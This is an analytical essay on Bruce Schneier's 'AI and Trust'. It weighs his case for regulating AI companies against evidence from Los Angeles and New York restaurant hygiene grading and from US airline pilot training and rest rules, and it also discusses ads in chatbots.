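# Bruce Schneier's "AI and Trust": restaurant inspections and airline safety as models for governing AI

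## Schneier's argument and its two kinds of trust

"AI and Trust" is an essay by Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist who has written about security since 1992 and is chief of security architecture at the software company Inrupt. Schneier asks how people manage to depend on strangers, and whether they will be able to depend on AI in the same way. He argues that laws and technical safeguards make strangers predictable, that governments back most of those safeguards, and that AI companies are not yet subject to comparable ones. His examples of strangers people depend on include a restaurant's cooks and an airline's pilot.

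The text has two main versions. Schneier gave the first as a talk at Harvard Kennedy School on 20 September 2023, and the school's Belfer Center published it late that year as Schneier's *AI and Trust* (2023). (The center's recommended citation gives the date as 27 November, and Schneier reposted the essay on his blog on 4 December.) He then rewrote it for a talk on 29 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, a computer-security meeting in San Francisco. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, printed that talk as Schneier's revised *AI and Trust* (2025). The 2023 version discusses trust at greater length and is the one that includes the examples of the cooks and the pilot.

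### The four premises

Schneier announces four claims at the start of the 2023 talk:

1. There are two kinds of trust, interpersonal and social, and people regularly confuse them.
2. AI will make the confusion worse. People will think of AI systems as friends when they are really services.
3. The corporations that control AI will take advantage of the confusion. They will not be trustworthy.
4. Creating trust in society is the job of government, so government must create the conditions for trustworthy AI. It should do this by regulating the organisations that control and use AI, and not the AI itself.

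Premises 1 to 3 do not prove premise 4, which also needs a claim that Schneier makes much later in the talk: "The market will not provide this on its own." Someone who thought competition or honest labelling could keep AI companies in line could accept the first three premises and still reject the fourth.

Premise 3 also depends on premise 2 less than their order suggests. Schneier's examples of companies exploiting their users today are Google results that lead with paid links and Amazon results full of products whose sellers paid for placement. Neither requires users to mistake a search tool for a friend. If he is right about AI, that confusion makes an existing kind of exploitation easier to carry out and harder to notice.

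### Where the two kinds of trust come from

Schneier uses "interpersonal trust" to mean trust in a person's character and intentions. Someone who trusts a friend expects the friend's good intentions to produce decent behaviour whatever comes up. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave reliably and predictably. We can be fairly sure that a stranger won't steal from us without knowing whether he wants to.

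The division comes from Schneier's 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, which listed four things that lead people to behave in a trustworthy way: innate morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies that constrain behaviour. He noted there that morals and reputation are informal, while laws and technologies scale better and so allow larger societies. By 2023 he thought he had missed how different the two pairs are. Morals and reputation work from person to person, through human connection and mutual vulnerability, and they support interpersonal trust. Laws and technologies "force us to act trustworthy", and they support social trust. This makes the theory useful for policy, because a government that wants more social trust knows to use laws and security technologies.

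Schneier illustrates the two kinds of trust with a parcel delivery. You can ask a friend to take the parcel across town, relying on what you know about them, or you can pay the post office. You don't need to know anything about the postal workers who handle it, because laws and technologies make the service dependable. Both methods work, but only the post office's can scale to a service as large as FedEx.

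Schneier admits that the growth has drawbacks. A system that serves millions has to run on rules, which mostly don't account for context and have prejudice built into them. He is more positive about bank loans, which once required a personal relationship with a banker and now come from an algorithm, with "many more options to choose from". One of the first commenters on Schneier's blog posting of *AI and Trust* (2023) objected that the options exist only for people the algorithm approves, and that everyone else has lost the human being they could have appealed to. That seems right to me as far as it goes. Schneier's parcel example obscures this drawback of social trust, because the post office rarely turns anyone away.

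### What other writers mean by trust

Survey researchers usually use "social trust" differently from Schneier, to mean generalized trust, the belief that most people can be trusted. Schneier blurs the two meanings when he says that the literature on high-trust and low-trust societies "is all about social trust". Someone who believes that most people are crooks can still eat out without worry because health inspectors exist. That person has little generalized trust but plenty of social trust in Schneier's sense. Surveys that show generalized trust rising or falling are therefore weak evidence for or against his argument.

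The sociologist Niklas Luhmann comes closer in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), where he separated confidence from trust by whether a person considers an alternative, regardless of how probable a bad outcome is. Someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and never thinks about it, has confidence. Someone who hires a babysitter after weighing the risk shows trust. When things go wrong, people who had confidence blame the world, while people who trusted regret their own choice.

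By this test, most of the strangers in Schneier's talk, such as other drivers, call for confidence rather than trust. The test also distinguishes between uses of AI in a way that Schneier's terms do not. Choosing a chatbot is an act of trust because the user could have chosen another, while being scored by a bank's algorithm calls for confidence because the applicant has no choice. Luhmann adds that either can turn into the other as alternatives appear or disappear, which fits Schneier's warning that people may end up with no choice but to entrust themselves to AI.

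Schneier's social trust is closest to what sociologists call system trust, which is trust that official sanctions and safeguards will work. Knowles and Richards applied this idea to AI in *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), two years before Schneier's talk. They point out that most people never choose to use a particular AI system and could not judge one anyway, so the public can only trust the wider arrangement that sets rules for the companies and punishes breaches. They conclude that public trust requires a regulatory system that people can see working. This is close to Schneier's premise 4, but it does not rely on any claim about friendship. Knowles and Richards start from people who are subject to AI, often without noticing it, whereas Schneier starts from a user talking to a chatbot.

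Philosophers make a harder objection, that social trust may not be trust at all. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Carolyn McLeod's Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Trust* illustrates reliance with an alarm clock, which resembles Schneier's opening example of trust, his phone waking him on time. When the clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed but has not been betrayed.

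Baier explained betrayal in terms of goodwill, but McLeod reports the objection that we seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill in them. Baier's sentence also includes a middle term, "let down", which most of the later literature ignores, according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*. Passengers would feel let down by an airline that skimped on maintenance, even if "betrayed" is too strong. So I don't think the philosophers' distinction invalidates Schneier's vocabulary. In a way it supports him, since his "category error" is much the same as treating reliance as trust.

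Schneier wants AI to be loyal, but he defines social trust only as reliability and predictability. A chatbot that sends every question about hotels to whichever chain paid the most would be entirely reliable, and anyone who knew the rule could predict it. Schneier would still call it a double agent, his term for a service that appears to act for its user while secretly serving its owner. He could reply that users cannot predict what the company hides from them, but then disclosure would fully solve the problem, and he asks for much more than disclosure. He has to add loyalty separately, through the fiduciary duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients.

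### The Uber example

Schneier says, without giving figures, that taxi driving used to be one of the country's most dangerous jobs and that Uber changed that. He says the driver and passenger can now each be confident that the other won't cheat or attack them, because both are "under constant surveillance and are competing for star rankings".

Uber's star rankings are a form of reputation that works among millions of strangers. Schneier's scheme, however, groups reputation with morals, as an interpersonal mechanism that does not scale. The scheme can accommodate the rankings only if it sorts mechanisms by whether they work through personal acquaintance or through a system, and accepts that reputation can do either. Schneier partly concedes this elsewhere in the 2023 text, where he writes that corporations are as immoral as "the law and their reputations" allow. (In 2025 he shortened this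 to what "they can get away with", which leaves out reputation.) This matters for AI because, if reputation can discipline strangers at scale, it might discipline AI companies too, without a government.

McLeod notes that, past some threshold, the more one person monitors another, the less the relationship counts as trust. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) based a definition of trust on this idea in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* and tested it in a mathematical model of repeated games. Each time players check whether a partner cooperated, their payoff falls slightly. A trusting player checks every round until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by a set threshold, then keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. Such strategies helped cooperation most when the temptation to cheat was large. They also helped when players sometimes defected by accident, because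 a player who doesn't see the defection keeps cooperating, whereas two players who copy each other's last move start retaliating.

Even if trust means less monitoring, a passenger can trust a driver who is under constant surveillance, because Uber does the checking instead of the passenger. I think relying on someone else to monitor describes social trust better than "reliability and predictability" does, and it covers the cook and the pilot as well. It also raises questions about how well the monitor does its job and whose interests it serves. Schneier passes over these questions in Uber's case, although Uber profits from every ride it supervises.

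### Friends, services and double agents

Schneier uses the term "friend/service confusion" for treating a company's service as if it were a friend. He argues that AI invites this confusion because its interface (how it presents itself) differs from its implementation (how it works inside). People tend to assume that the two match, as they do in other people. They also match in a government, which is bureaucratic inside and feels bureaucratic to deal with, so nobody takes it for a person. Corporations already cause some confusion, because customers mistake the organisation for its spokesperson. A chatbot talks like a person but is a corporate system inside, and Schneier thinks this gap is wider than in anything people have met before.

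In Schneier's account, intimacy and dependence also make the problem worse. A personal assistant is more useful the more information it has about its user, so people will want it with them all day and will come to use it as a therapist and life coach. People have to trust the local police because there are no other police. They may have to rely on a few AI companies in the same way, and a friendly voice makes that imbalance of power easy to forget.

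Schneier argues that none of this is inevitable, because a company could build an assistant that felt more like a search engine. He still calls the personification of chatbots a design choice by organisations that want market share and profit in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (Schneier, 2026).

Schneier does not measure how many users are confused, and the claim is hard to test because a person can know that a chatbot is a product and confide in it anyway. There is better evidence that users confide in chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed its users' conversations and reported in *Claude is a space to think* that an "appreciable portion" were sensitive or deeply personal, like those one might have with a trusted adviser. That may be enough for Schneier's argument, because a double agent needs access to its victim's confidences, whatever the victim believes about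 it.

### Advertising in chatbots

In 2023 Schneier asked whether a chatbot would recommend a hotel because it was the best deal or because the AI company had taken a kickback. This was speculation then, but in 2026 the most widely used chatbot began showing ads, so his prediction can now be compared with events.

OpenAI set out its rules for ads in ChatGPT in January, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. They would be clearly labeled and separate from the answer, and advertisers would not see conversations. The test began in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI matched each ad to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. It kept ads away from the topics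 of health and politics.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by 31 August, less than 200 days after launch. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. (The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83.) In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* also announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which are sponsored by businesses and can chat with users who click an ad. Google seems to be heading the same way. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes an opening for an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini chatbot that use context from several messages in a chat. Google later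 made the job title less explicit but didn't change the description.

Schneier correctly predicted that commercial interests would enter the conversation and that companies would use its intimacy, since OpenAI now uses past chats to help select ads. But he also predicted that chatbots would serve those interests secretly, like double agents, whereas OpenAI labels its ads. Nothing in the evidence reviewed here shows that an advertiser has changed an answer. For now, ChatGPT seems to serve advertisers openly, which is milder than what Schneier predicted.

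OpenAI also reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence against Schneier's argument, because he fears that people will keep trusting services that don't deserve it. We would expect trust to hold steady whether he is right or wrong.

Defenders of the market have a decent reply to Schneier. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placement. It argued that, unlike with a list of search results, users may be unable to tell which of a model's recommendations have a commercial motive if advertising influences its responses. Schneier makes nearly the same point, and Anthropic hopes to profit by making it. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised during the Super Bowl, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* cites a social-media analysis in which Anthropic's ads drew the warmer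 response. OpenAI's users can avoid ads by paying for a higher tier, or on the free tier by accepting fewer messages a day. Companies are therefore competing over the conduct that worries Schneier, and his flat statement that the market will not provide trustworthy AI looks too strong.

I still wouldn't rely much on the reply. Forrester expects most consumers to accept ads in exchange for free access, which suggests that few will switch. Anthropic promised only to be open about its reasons if it changes course, and it observed that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company introduces them. Disclosure covers only what the company chooses to label. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* discusses the objection that users can't check whether OpenAI has tilted an answer towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or the fine-tuning. A competitor's customers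 can't check its promises either. This seems to me the strongest part of Schneier's case for an outside authority, and it holds even if every company is currently telling the truth.

### What changed in 2025

In the revised talk, Schneier merged the old premises 2 and 3 and added a new premise that trust in AI is also a security problem, and above all a problem of integrity. Security specialists traditionally promise confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), availability (the system is there when needed) and integrity, which in the narrow sense means that nobody has tampered with the data. Schneier widens integrity to mean that data and computation are correct and complete from collection to deletion. Attacks on integrity include stickers on a road sign that fool a self-driving car and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that an AI system reads. Honest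 mistakes also count as breaches of integrity.

The addition fills a gap in Schneier's 2023 argument, which treated the company behind the AI as almost the only threat. His 2025 argument also covers assistants that fail their users because a criminal or a foreign government has compromised them, which could happen even if the company were loyal. He therefore asks for minimum security standards alongside laws on transparency and on double agents. He also now says explicitly that trustworthy AI "works in your interest", which partly supplies the loyalty missing from his definition of social trust.

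But Schneier cut the proposal for fiduciary duties, the part of the 2023 text that dealt most directly with loyalty. He also cut the passage on interface and implementation, as well as the cooks, the pilot and the fast-food restaurant whose teenage staff serve safe meals. He kept one sentence about the health and safety codes that let people board a plane or eat at a restaurant without worry.

Those cuts weaken the new version at one point. Near the end, Schneier concedes that governments have "a lot of trouble" regulating corporations, and asks why anyone should expect them to manage AI. He answers that they have to, which is a reason to want regulation to succeed but not evidence that it can. The missing examples of the cooks and the pilot were the closest he came to offering such evidence.

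## Restaurant inspection and what it achieves

In the 2023 talk, Schneier says that at a restaurant he trusts "the system of health codes" that the cooks and waiters work under, rather than the cooks and waiters themselves. He adds that the food at a fast-food restaurant that employs teenagers is "probably safer than in high-end restaurants", because corporate systems guide everything the staff do. He gives no evidence for either claim, and the first is about rules written by a government while the second is about a company's own procedures. American health departments score restaurant kitchens, though, and economists and lawyers have studied the scores.

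### How an inspection works

The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a model food code. Many states and cities base their rules on it, and local health departments do most of the inspecting. The FDA recommends at least two inspections a year, but most departments fall short, according to *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions by the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho.

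Ho describes the procedure that New York City adopted in 2010. An inspector arrives unannounced, about once a year, and adds points for each violation, so a high score is bad. For instance, hot food must stay at 140°F or above. Two dishes below that temperature add eight points, and three add nine. A restaurant with fewer than 14 points gets an A on the spot. Otherwise a different inspector visits about a month later, and the second score decides the grade. A score of 14 to 27 is a B, and 28 or more is a C. A restaurant that misses an A again can post a "grade pending" card until its hearing. Very high scores are supposed to lead to further visits, and the city can close a restaurant at any time if it endangers public health.

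Los Angeles County instead starts at 100 and deducts five points for food at the wrong temperature, three for signs of cockroaches and two for a dirty toilet. Before 1998 its inspectors could not issue fines, and the public did not see the scores, as Jin and Leslie (2005) explain in *The Case in Support of Restaurant Hygiene Grade Cards*. The county closed a restaurant only for a severe problem such as an infestation, or for two consecutive scores below 60, and let it reopen once the owner had fixed the problem. A kitchen could score 61 year after year without penalty. Only about a quarter of restaurants had what would later count as A-grade hygiene.

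### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously for grade cards, which hang where customers can see them and show a letter grade for the restaurant's latest inspection. Inspectors issued the first cards on 16 January 1998, giving an A to restaurants that scored 90 or more.

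The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie saw a natural experiment because restaurants had had no time to prepare. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), they matched inspection results with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors visited on random dates, so some restaurants had cards while similar ones did not yet. Cities within the county also made posting the cards compulsory at different times, and until then owners could choose whether to display them.

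Compulsory posting raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and voluntary posting raised them by 3.9%. Customers also responded to the grade cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Higher scores do not prove that kitchens got cleaner, because inspectors may have become more lenient. After the grade cards were introduced, scores clustered at exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think this was most likely because inspectors overlooked a violation or two to spare a restaurant a B, so they also examined hospital records. In 1998, admissions for digestive illnesses that people nearly always catch from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Using a statistical model that included other digestive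 disorders as a comparison, they attributed a 20% fall to compulsory posting. In a later analysis with county health officials, they used data for 1993 to 2000 and a revised definition of foodborne illness, and estimated the fall at 13.1%.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after 2003. Officials or commentators cited the 20% illness figure in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) examined in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*.

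### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and his co-authors took up the question while designing a randomized trial of grading for Seattle and King County. They found that hospital admissions for food poisoning fluctuate so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, and wondered why Los Angeles had been different. So they collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, along with the illness reports that California requires from doctors and laboratories.

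The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. It hit Southern California and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's hospital data began. The main source seems to have been eggs from a single large ranch. Northern California largely escaped, so a comparison between Los Angeles and the rest of the state mistook the end of the outbreak for an effect of the cards. Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants at all, makes a better comparison:

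| Year | Los Angeles County, salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County, salmonella cases per 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, yet the model estimated almost the same fall in hospital admissions for them as for Los Angeles.

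They found a flaw in the model as well. Write F for the change in (logged) foodborne admissions after January 1998 and D for the change in other digestive admissions. The effect of the cards should then be

(F in Los Angeles − F elsewhere) − (D in Los Angeles − D elsewhere).

Jin and Leslie's model wrongly assumed that foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact, foodborne admissions were falling in those years while other digestive admissions were rising. The assumption also removed the rest of California, the intended control group, from the estimate, leaving only the difference between the two trends within Los Angeles. Once Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California as the control group, the effect disappeared.

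Jin and Leslie defended the original conclusion in a 2019 reply, published in the same journal under the same title. They wrote that Los Angeles improved relative to central and northern California, though not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have had spillover effects on the neighbouring counties.

This is hard to believe, for reasons Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) set out in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is 120 miles from Los Angeles. Inspectors needed months to visit Los Angeles County's roughly 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have started there and spread slowly. In the model, however, the effect is the same size across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. The decline had also begun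 in 1994, more than three years before any restaurant posted a grade card.

The 20% figure should therefore be dropped, and the 13.1% figure has the same problems, according to Ho and colleagues. The cards may still have improved health. The rejoinder's comparison with the rest of Southern California has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way for 1998, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Ho and colleagues did not dispute the findings on scores and revenue.

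### Inspection without the cards

All of these studies test the posting of grades, not inspection itself. Los Angeles already inspected its restaurants before it introduced the cards in 1998, so health codes could be doing a great deal of good even if the cards had no effect.

There is little direct evidence of what restaurant inspection achieves, largely because researchers have no uninspected restaurants to compare with. Ho notes that studies have reached different conclusions about whether restaurants with poor scores cause more illness. By 2005 several studies had suggested that more frequent inspections and staff training make kitchens cleaner, but none had found that they reduced reported illness. Jin and Leslie call regulation and inspection without posted grades "a fairly imperfect device" for ensuring good hygiene. But they say it helps that inspectors teach staff about safe food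 handling and that the rules require every restaurant to have a certified food handler.

The response to the salmonella outbreak supports Schneier's argument somewhat better than the grade cards do. After the outbreak, the ranch began pasteurising its eggs, and California expanded its egg-safety programme, with salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter production rules. Ho and colleagues think these measures probably played a substantial role in the decline. Nobody ran a controlled test of them either, but unlike the grade cards, they fit the timing and geography of the decline. If this is right, diners in Los Angeles and Orange County became safer because of changes at a few egg producers. Schneier's opening list of the strangers he trusted that morning includes "the entire food supply chain", which is a better example for his argument than the restaurant's own health code.

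### When inspectors disagree

A health code also needs inspectors who apply it consistently. New York's city comptroller audited the city's 2008 restaurant inspections and looked at 67 inspectors who had each made more than 100 visits that year. The city was supposed to assign restaurants at random, so the inspectors' average scores should have been similar. Ho reports that the overall average was 25 points, but some inspectors averaged 15 and others 50. Under the grading system introduced two years later, 15 points would earn a B and 50 a very bad C.

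Ho then tested whether a New York restaurant's score in one inspection round predicted its score in the next. He compared the first visits in successive rounds for 14,552 restaurants and found that the earlier score explained less than 2% of the variation in the later one. Restaurants that scored in the A range had a 37% chance of an A-range score in the next round, compared with 20% for restaurants that scored in the C range. Per Se, which has three Michelin stars, scored 23 points, then 8 on re-inspection (an A), then 41 in the next round. Some of the variation must be real change, since restaurants with bad scores have a reason to clean up. But Ho found just as little consistency among restaurants that had earned an A both times.

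San Diego's earlier scores predicted later ones better than New York's did, explaining about 25% of the variation, but nearly every restaurant there got an A. Ho suspects that New York's scoring sheet is part of the problem. It lists 68 kinds of violation, compared with San Diego's 48, and allows a wide range of points for many of them. For example, it assigns six points for 30 fresh mouse droppings in one area and seven for 31.

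Grading also changed how New York's inspectors behaved. Before grading, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, when 13 was the worst score that still earned an A, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14. The new re-inspections took up staff time, and 58% of them went to restaurants in the B range. Follow-up visits to the worst restaurants fell from between 8% and 15% of all inspections to under 5%. The city was also hiring inspectors, so the number of these visits may have fallen less than their share of inspections did. Ho looked for a health benefit in complaints to the city's phone line and in Google searches for "food poisoning", and found none. Both are crude measures, and he had less than two years of data.

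Inspection scores are not mostly noise everywhere. In Los Angeles before the cards, they measured real differences between restaurants, if roughly. Two scores for the same restaurant differed by 8.8 points on average, compared with 13.5 for two restaurants picked at random.

### Is fast food safer?

Jin and Leslie test Schneier's second claim fairly directly in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (2009). They used 127,111 Los Angeles inspections from July 1995 to December 1998 and separated out chain restaurants and those listed in the Zagat guide, which covered about 4% of the county's restaurants, mostly expensive ones.

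| Restaurants | Average score before grade cards | Average score after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 76.8 | 89.6 |
| Zagat-listed | 77.4 | 89.0 |
| Chains, company-owned | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chains, franchised | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| Burger King, company-owned | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Burger King, franchised | 82.1 | 94.1 |
| McDonald's, company-owned | 81.1 | 91.5 |
| McDonald's, franchised | 81.8 | 92.7 |

(The county also changed its scoring rules during these years, so the gaps within a column are more informative than the rise between the two.)

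The data support Schneier's guess. Chains scored about five points higher than the Zagat restaurants before the cards were introduced and about four points higher afterwards. The scores measure hygiene, not illness, and the data are almost thirty years old. Not every chain sells fast food, but the six largest chains in the data all did.

He credits the corporate systems that control the staff, but that is only part of the explanation. Jin and Leslie argue that a company bothers with such systems because it has a reputation to protect. A customer who gets sick at one Burger King may avoid all of them, whereas an independent restaurant in a tourist district may never serve the same customer twice. To test this, they reasoned that a card in the window gives a restaurant a similar reason to stay clean, so if reputation was what kept chains clean, the cards should help independents more. As they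 predicted, chains improved by 3.9 points less than independents.

That result is less decisive than it looks, because chains started higher and had less room to improve, and scores bunched together after 1998. The lead of company-owned chains over the average restaurant hardly changed relative to the spread of scores. Jin and Leslie partly answer this objection with a further test, which found that among restaurants with equal scores after the cards were introduced, the chains had scored 2.7 points higher beforehand.

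The owner of a single franchised restaurant gets all the savings from skimping on hygiene but bears only part of the damage to the brand. Before the grade cards, franchised restaurants did score slightly lower than company-owned ones in the same chain, by about 0.7 points after adjustments. The gap closed once each restaurant had its own grade. Burger King fits this pattern very well, but McDonald's does not fit it at all.

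Jin and Leslie estimate that brand reputation improved hygiene at chains by about 70% as much as the cards improved scores at independents. But chains made up only 11% of the county's restaurants, and the county inspected them too, so the estimate can't be used to tell how clean a chain would be without any health code. Law and reputation also worked together. The county used the cards to make restaurants reveal what its inspectors already knew, and customers punished restaurants for poor hygiene. The cards added no new hygiene standards or fines.

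A burger chain's reputation, like Uber's star rankings, gives strangers a reason to behave well on a large scale, and AI companies also have famous brands to protect. But customers can punish a company only for what they find out about. Before 1998, diners in Los Angeles did not reward cleaner kitchens because they could not see into them, and chatbot users cannot see into the model either.

### Sandwiches, food trucks and checklists

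The comparison between AI and food has since become a political slogan. In 2026 the physicist and AI-safety campaigner Max Tegmark complained that AI is less regulated than a sandwich, and the Texas congressman Greg Casar compared AI with a food truck. The complaint is about legal powers, so it depends only on an official being able to enter a filthy kitchen and close it, not on how much illness inspections prevent.

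A bigger problem with restaurant inspection as a model for AI rules is that it relies on a list of known hazards and simple ways to check for them, such as putting a thermometer in the rice. It is disputed whether AI has an equivalent list. Some of what Schneier wants could be included, such as whether a company discloses when it is using AI and how it trained the system. The betrayal he fears most would be much harder to list, because an assistant that quietly favours the company that owns it may give answers that each look reasonable on their own. Schneier says that enforcement requires "the ability to recognize when those laws are being broken". New York's inspectors had a list so detailed that it included counts of mouse droppings, and their average scores still ranged from 15 to 50. AI inspectors would probably disagree even more, because their list would be vaguer.

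## Airline safety and how it is produced

Schneier's other example is the flight he took on the morning of his 2023 talk. He trusted the individual pilot less than "the airline that puts well-trained and well-rested pilots in cockpits on schedule". US law defines both "well-trained" and "well-rested", largely in hours, and Congress ordered both definitions revised after a crash in 2009.

### Well-trained pilots

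An American airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Captains must then pass a proficiency check every 12 months in the type of aircraft they fly, and complete either a check or an approved simulator course every six months, under the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*. A captain's medical certificate lasts a year if the pilot was examined before turning 40 and six months if examined at 40 or older, according to *§ 61.23 Medical certificates* in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

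On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. The control column began to shake, which warns pilots that the wing is about to stall. The captain pulled it back, the wing stalled, and the aircraft hit a house. The crash killed all 49 people aboard and one person on the ground.

In *Colgan Findings* (2022), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, first concluded that the crew was "properly certificated and qualified". Its other findings show that this guaranteed little. The captain had long-standing weaknesses in basic aircraft control that nobody had adequately addressed. Colgan's training records were too sparse to reveal his pattern of poor performance, and the company had not used all the available information when it judged whether the two pilots were suitable. The flight operated under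 the name Continental Connection, so passengers who trusted "the airline", as Schneier does, may have been thinking of the wrong company.

Congress responded in 2010 by requiring first officers (co-pilots) to hold the same certificate as captains. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allowed some exceptions in its *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013). Military pilots can qualify with 750 flight hours, and graduates of aviation degree programs with 1,000 or 1,250.

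The FAA estimated that Congress's requirement would cost $6.4 billion over 20 years, before the savings from those exceptions. It listed the benefits as "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". Every captain already had 1,500 hours, and so did the first officers in most of the accidents it studied. Both Colgan pilots had more than 2,000. The FAA expected more benefit from its own training course, which included 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators and covered subjects such as stall recovery and working as a crew. It estimated that the course and a related licensing requirement would cost $313 million and prevent accidents costing $577 million.

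The pilots' union defends the 1,500-hour requirement. ALPA (2026) points out that American airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the new regulation, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. But first officers did not have to comply until August 2013, so more than three years of that improvement came before the requirement took effect. The new training course and new rest rules arrived in the same period, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes. The union also has an interest in a rule that makes pilots scarcer.

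### Well-rested pilots

The rest rules took effect in January 2014. Under the FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), an airline must give pilots 10 hours off before a duty period that includes flying, with a chance to sleep for at least eight of them. Pilots must also get 30 consecutive hours off in every seven days, up from 24. A standard two-pilot crew can spend eight or nine hours at the controls, depending on when the duty period starts. The limit on the whole duty period also depends on the number of flights, because take-offs and landings are the most demanding part of the job. These are some of the current limits in eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*:

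| Start of duty (in the time zone the pilot is used to) | Maximum hours, one or two flights | Maximum hours, four flights | Maximum hours, seven or more flights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 5:00 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 7:00 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 | 13 | 11.5 |
| 5:00 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 | 11 | 9 |

Airlines have to give pilots the opportunity to sleep, and pilots have to use it. The FAA proposed that airlines also assess their pilots for fatigue, but dropped the idea after receiving more than 8,000 comments on the draft rules. So a pilot legally counts as well rested if they have had the chance to rest and don't report being unfit.

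These rules might not have prevented the Colgan crash. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but it could not determine how much fatigue contributed to their mistakes. Its board voted down a proposal to list fatigue as a contributing factor, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Probe blames pilot errors for Colgan Air's Buffalo crash*.

The economic case was also close. The FAA's central estimate of the benefits was $376 million, slightly less than the $390 million cost, and the agency relied on benefits it had not quantified to make up the difference.

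The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2014) estimated that covering cargo flights would cost $452 million and bring benefits of $3 million to $10 million, mainly because a cargo crash kills few people. Cargo airlines may therefore choose whether to adopt the rest rules. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012), the president of one cargo pilots' union objected that Congress had not meant the FAA to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right".

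FedEx, Schneier's example of a service that social trust makes possible, flies its parcels under this exemption. Its customers can rely on their parcels arriving without knowing how long the pilot slept, because the risk from a tired pilot falls on the crew and people on the ground. A service can therefore be predictable for its customers without being safe for everyone else, and Schneier's definition of social trust covers only predictability.

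### The layers behind the pilot

Passengers also depend on people other than the pilots. The FAA certifies the design of each aircraft type, the factory's production system, each finished aircraft and the airline that operates it. It must also approve any change to an approved design.

When an aircraft crashes, the NTSB investigates. It has been fully independent of the FAA since 1975, and it can recommend rules but not impose them. Because it did not write the rules, it is freer to criticize them, as it did in the Colgan case, when it found that the FAA's standards for supervising fast-growing airlines did not guarantee that the airlines would manage the resulting risks. Litigants cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

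Most mistakes do not end in a crash, and often only the crew knows about them. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the report. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

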